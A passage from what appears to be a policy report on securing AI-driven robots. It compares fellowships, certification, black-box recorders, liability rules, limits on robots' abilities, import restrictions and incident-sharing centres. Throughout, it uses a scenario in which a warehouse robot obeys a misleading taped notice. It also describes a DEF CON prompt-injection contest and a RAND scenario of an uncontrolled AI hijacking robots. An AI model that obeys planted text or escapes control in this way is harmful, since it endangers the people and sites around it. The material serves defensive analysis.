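Some people would rather widen the existing professions than create a new one, and robotics engineers have begun to do so. The September 2026 programme of SafeComp, a conference on the safety and security of computer systems, lists a talk on a single framework for safety, security and AI assurance by Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics. A robotics workshop in July, *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots*, covered decision safety, using the example of a robot that should not break an egg while shopping but has to break one to make an omelette.

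Cybersecurity companies are also moving into robot security, with much more money than the new field has. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* reports that Exein raised $270 million to build security into robots at the chip level, and that Claroty raised $150 million to monitor the networks around them. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target login details, cloud services and update channels. If that is right, existing security skills will prevent many attacks, and companies should not wait for a new profession.

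VicOne, which moved into robots from car security, has extended its work beyond chips and networks. For the DEF CON hacker conference in 2026, it prepared a contest in which teams attack simulated robots using prompt injection, tampered models and misleading images, as well as weaknesses in firmware and cloud services. A security company can therefore learn to test for the notice. VicOne also says that it tracked more than 20 public incidents and reports of flaws in 18 months. That count is a poor guide to how often robots are attacked, because it mixes attacks with researchers' discoveries and comes from a company that sells protection.

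The strongest argument for this approach is that security teams and safety engineers already have budgets, procedures and some authority to stop a machine, while a graduate of a 12-week fellowship starts with none of these. An argument against it is that companies buy what their security and safety staff already know how to ask for. The money that Exein and Claroty raised would help to protect chips and networks, but that protection would not stop a robot from following instructions it reads on a sheet of paper.

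These two approaches can be combined. Researchers in the new field could work out how to test a robot's response to misleading text, and a plant's safety engineers could then run the test after each model update. But someone has to write the test so that engineers can run it without an AI researcher's help, and academics get little career reward for that work.

### Certification before a robot goes on sale

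Perlo and colleagues want governments to require AI-driven robots to pass a safety evaluation before people may use them in public. Each robot would have a model card, which describes how the developer trained the model, how it performed on safety tests, and where the robot is meant to work. Governments could forbid using the robot anywhere else and audit the manufacturers. The tests would vary with the risk, so a toy would face easier ones than a driverless limousine.

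One proposal is for a government to set up a national testing laboratory within its AI safety institute, or to give the job to private companies. The proposal describes it as unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, to evaluate these machines. Government institutes have experience of attacking AI models, but the UK's, called the AI Security Institute since 2025, would still need robots, mock rooms and people who understand functional safety. Taxpayers would fund a laboratory within an institute, and manufacturers would pay to comply, probably passing the cost on to buyers.

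The main difficulty is that certification may begin before anyone has a valid test. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that few reliable benchmarks exist for these robots and recommend more research to create them. A weak test can still be useful, but it can do harm if buyers rely on it too much.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 unsafe robot models come onto the market in a year and buyers' own tests catch half of them, so 10 get through. A new certification test catches 40% of the unsafe models and lets 12 through. If buyers keep up their own tests, and the two kinds of test miss different things at random, then

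20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6

unsafe models get through, which is an improvement. If buyers trust the certificate and stop testing, all 12 get through, which is worse than having no certificate. A government that certifies robots early therefore has to tell buyers plainly what the test did not cover. It could also begin by requiring only the model card, which has some value even when the test results in it are poor.

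Perlo and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which only robots with a quantitative proof of safety could be used. Such a proof would be very reassuring for a narrow machine, but for a general-purpose robot it faces the specification problem that Amodei and colleagues described.

### Recorders and a company that must answer

Two other recommendations from Perlo and colleagues would help after an attack. One is a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, that would store what the robot sensed in the minutes before something went wrong and, if possible, the model's reasoning. They want future industry standards to require it. In the warehouse case, it would show what the robot saw, which is one of the hardest things to establish.

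But a recorder that keeps only the last few minutes would probably miss the notice. Putting down the first carton is too uneventful to trigger a save, and the supervisor may not find the pile until morning. A better design for this robot would keep one image of every carton, or 400 images a night, which an ordinary memory card could hold. However, an intruder might steal the images, which would also show staff at work. Perlo and colleagues recognise this conflict between accountability and privacy but leave it for later discussion.

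They also call the EU's existing rules on records contradictory, because one law requires keeping records for a year and another for at least six months. A manufacturer that keeps its records for a year satisfies both, so this is less of an obstacle than they suggest. There is a more serious gap in the rules on what the records have to contain.

The other recommendation is to name a company that must answer for a robot acting on its own. The idea comes from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the company that runs the fleet, responsible in place of the driver. A similar rule for robots would prevent the developer, robot maker, integrator and operator from blaming one another. The named company would need contracts that give it access to the model and the building, so that it could inspect what it must answer for.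 Perlo and colleagues also worry that heavy liability could discourage useful robots, particularly while it is unclear how courts will apply existing rules to them.

Robey, Perlo and Barez co-wrote both this paper and the one in *Science Robotics*, so the two are not independent evidence that researchers agree on what to do.

### Limiting what a robot is able to do

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) start from a more extreme danger in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND. In their scenario, an enemy state or an AI system beyond human control takes over large numbers of robots with the help of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive, but many of their measures would also work against a much less capable attacker.

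One proposal arranges the measures as a pyramid. At the base, manufacturers design robots to be safe and to fail gracefully. Physical security and cybersecurity form the middle layer, and laws, liability and bans form the top. An important principle from cybersecurity is least functionality, which means giving a machine only the abilities its job requires. This limits the harm a hacker can do, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid.

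Least functionality is easier to apply to a robot's body than to its model. An engineer can fit a shorter arm or a weaker motor, but a VLA model usually starts from a general language model and keeps abilities the job may not need, including some ability to read. A warehouse that wanted a robot unable to understand the notice could not simply leave that ability out.

The paper gives nine examples of possible rules. The table below applies four of them to the warehouse; the effects are inferences.

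| Possible rule | Effect on the taped notice | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robots must respond to transmitters that tell them to keep away | A transmitter beside the exit could stop the robot from putting cartons there | An attacker with a transmitter could drive robots out of an aisle unless the signals are authenticated |
| Robots may receive updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations | None | Urgent repairs wait until each robot returns to charge |
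| Robots may receive wireless signals only from authorised controllers | None | A model in the cloud could not run the robot unless its server counted as authorised |
| Some robots must have limited speed, range of movement and force | A limit on range could keep the arm away from the exit | The same limit may prevent useful work |

The transmitter is the most useful of these against the notice, provided that the robot's controller responds to the signal without going through the model. It is a movable version of the forbidden zone and has the same weakness.

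Vermeer and colleagues write that nearly all, if not all, restrictions on combinations of abilities in robots would harm economic competitiveness. Manufacturers would have to comply with a ban, including foreign ones that want to sell in the United States, but they could follow its wording while evading its purpose. Inspectors would also struggle to check so many robots.

The paper recommends dedicated public institutions and cites three American transport agencies as examples: the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation; the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents; and the Transportation Security Administration. An independent investigator would suit robots well because it could bring together the evidence that the operator, integrator and developer each hold, which no single company can demand from the others. However, accident investigators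 normally start work after a death or serious damage, so they might never hear of a blocked exit that hurt nobody.

The authors call these comparisons imperfect and do not estimate what a robot agency would cost or how many attacks it would prevent. RAND's listed funders include Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Penn Engineering also names that organisation among the funders of the work behind the *Science Robotics* paper. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

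### Restricting robots by where they come from

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that the United States counter China's strength in robotics, because Chinese suppliers could give their government access to American homes and workplaces. The US government has since acted on a similar concern with a measure that Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported in July. The measure is narrower in practice than that headline suggests. ChinaTalk explains that it covers new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts, and a Unitree salesperson said that the company had obtained licences for all its current models.

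Such a restriction could reduce the risk that a supplier deliberately tampers with a robot. It would not fix accidental flaws in robots already on sale, and an American robot could obey the notice just as easily as a Chinese one. It may also make independent testing more expensive, because laboratories such as Convergent Robotics may find it harder to get future models of Unitree's cheap robots.

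### Sharing reports of attacks

Under the measures so far, a second warehouse would not reliably learn about the notice found in the first. The Robotic Hacking Community's new database is a start. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers can exploit most of the robot weaknesses in it without touching the machine, which gives owners a reason to secure network and radio connections first. But the database collects published flaws, and the warehouse's supervisor has only a photograph and a pile of cartons to report.

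In 2015, the year of the Jeep recall, carmakers set up a centre for sharing information about cyber threats. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a similar centre for robots, although the White House has recommended one for threats to AI in critical infrastructure. A robot centre would need a report form that covers a robot's behaviour as well as its software. The form might have fields for a photograph of the notice, the model version, the lighting, how many times the robot saw the notice and how many times it obeyed. The centre could send the details to operators of the same model first, and publish them once most sites had a fix.

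Companies would also need a reason to report. RAND's list leaves out NASA's confidential system, through which pilots and others in aviation can report near misses. People who report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. Similar protection might persuade a shift supervisor to report the cartons instead of quietly moving them. It would have to leave injured people free to sue, and it would do little to persuade a company that fears bad publicity more than a fine.

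Membership fees could fund a centre, but they might keep out small operators, which are the least likely to have their own security staff. Public money would avoid this. Robot makers may prefer a centre that only members can consult, while researchers and customers would learn more from an open one.

### The proposals against the gaps

The entries below assume that each proposal works roughly as its supporters intend, which in most cases nobody has yet tested.

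| Proposal | Who would pay or comply | Gap it could close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships, workshops and a course | Donors | Too few people who know both robots and AI safety | Who is accountable in a given company; links with cybersecurity unless the organisers seek them |
| Independent attacks on real robots | Donors or robot companies | The missing test with misleading text or objects | Who repairs the model, and whether it is safe in a particular building |
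| Written rules, checks at several stages and safety training | Model developers, robot makers, integrators | Reliance on a single safeguard | Hazards that nobody included |
| Separate software that accepts or refuses the model's actions | Robot makers and integrators | The unclear boundary between the model and the rest of the robot | Knowledge of what each place in the building is for |
| Better security for shared robot software | Robot makers, donors or alliance members | Forged messages and slow repairs in common code | Misleading text in a genuine image |
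| Joint inspection | Robot makers | Conflicts between safety and security measures | Dangers without an accepted test; changes after the inspection |
| Wider work for existing professions | Employers and their customers | Lack of staff with authority to act | Attacks that buyers don't know to ask about |
| Certification and model cards | Manufacturers and taxpayers | Buyers' lack of information before a purchase | The lack of a valid test, until researchers develop one |
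| Recorders and a named responsible company | Manufacturers or fleet operators | Missing evidence and disputes over who must answer | Prevention of the first attack |
| Limits on robots' abilities, with a public agency | Manufacturers and taxpayers | Harm that a hijacked robot could do | Misuse within the permitted limits |
| Import restrictions | Importers and buyers | Some risk of deliberate tampering by a foreign supplier | Accidental flaws and misleading notices |
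| A centre for sharing reports | Members or taxpayers | Attacks that spread from one site to the next | Attacks that nobody recognises or reports |
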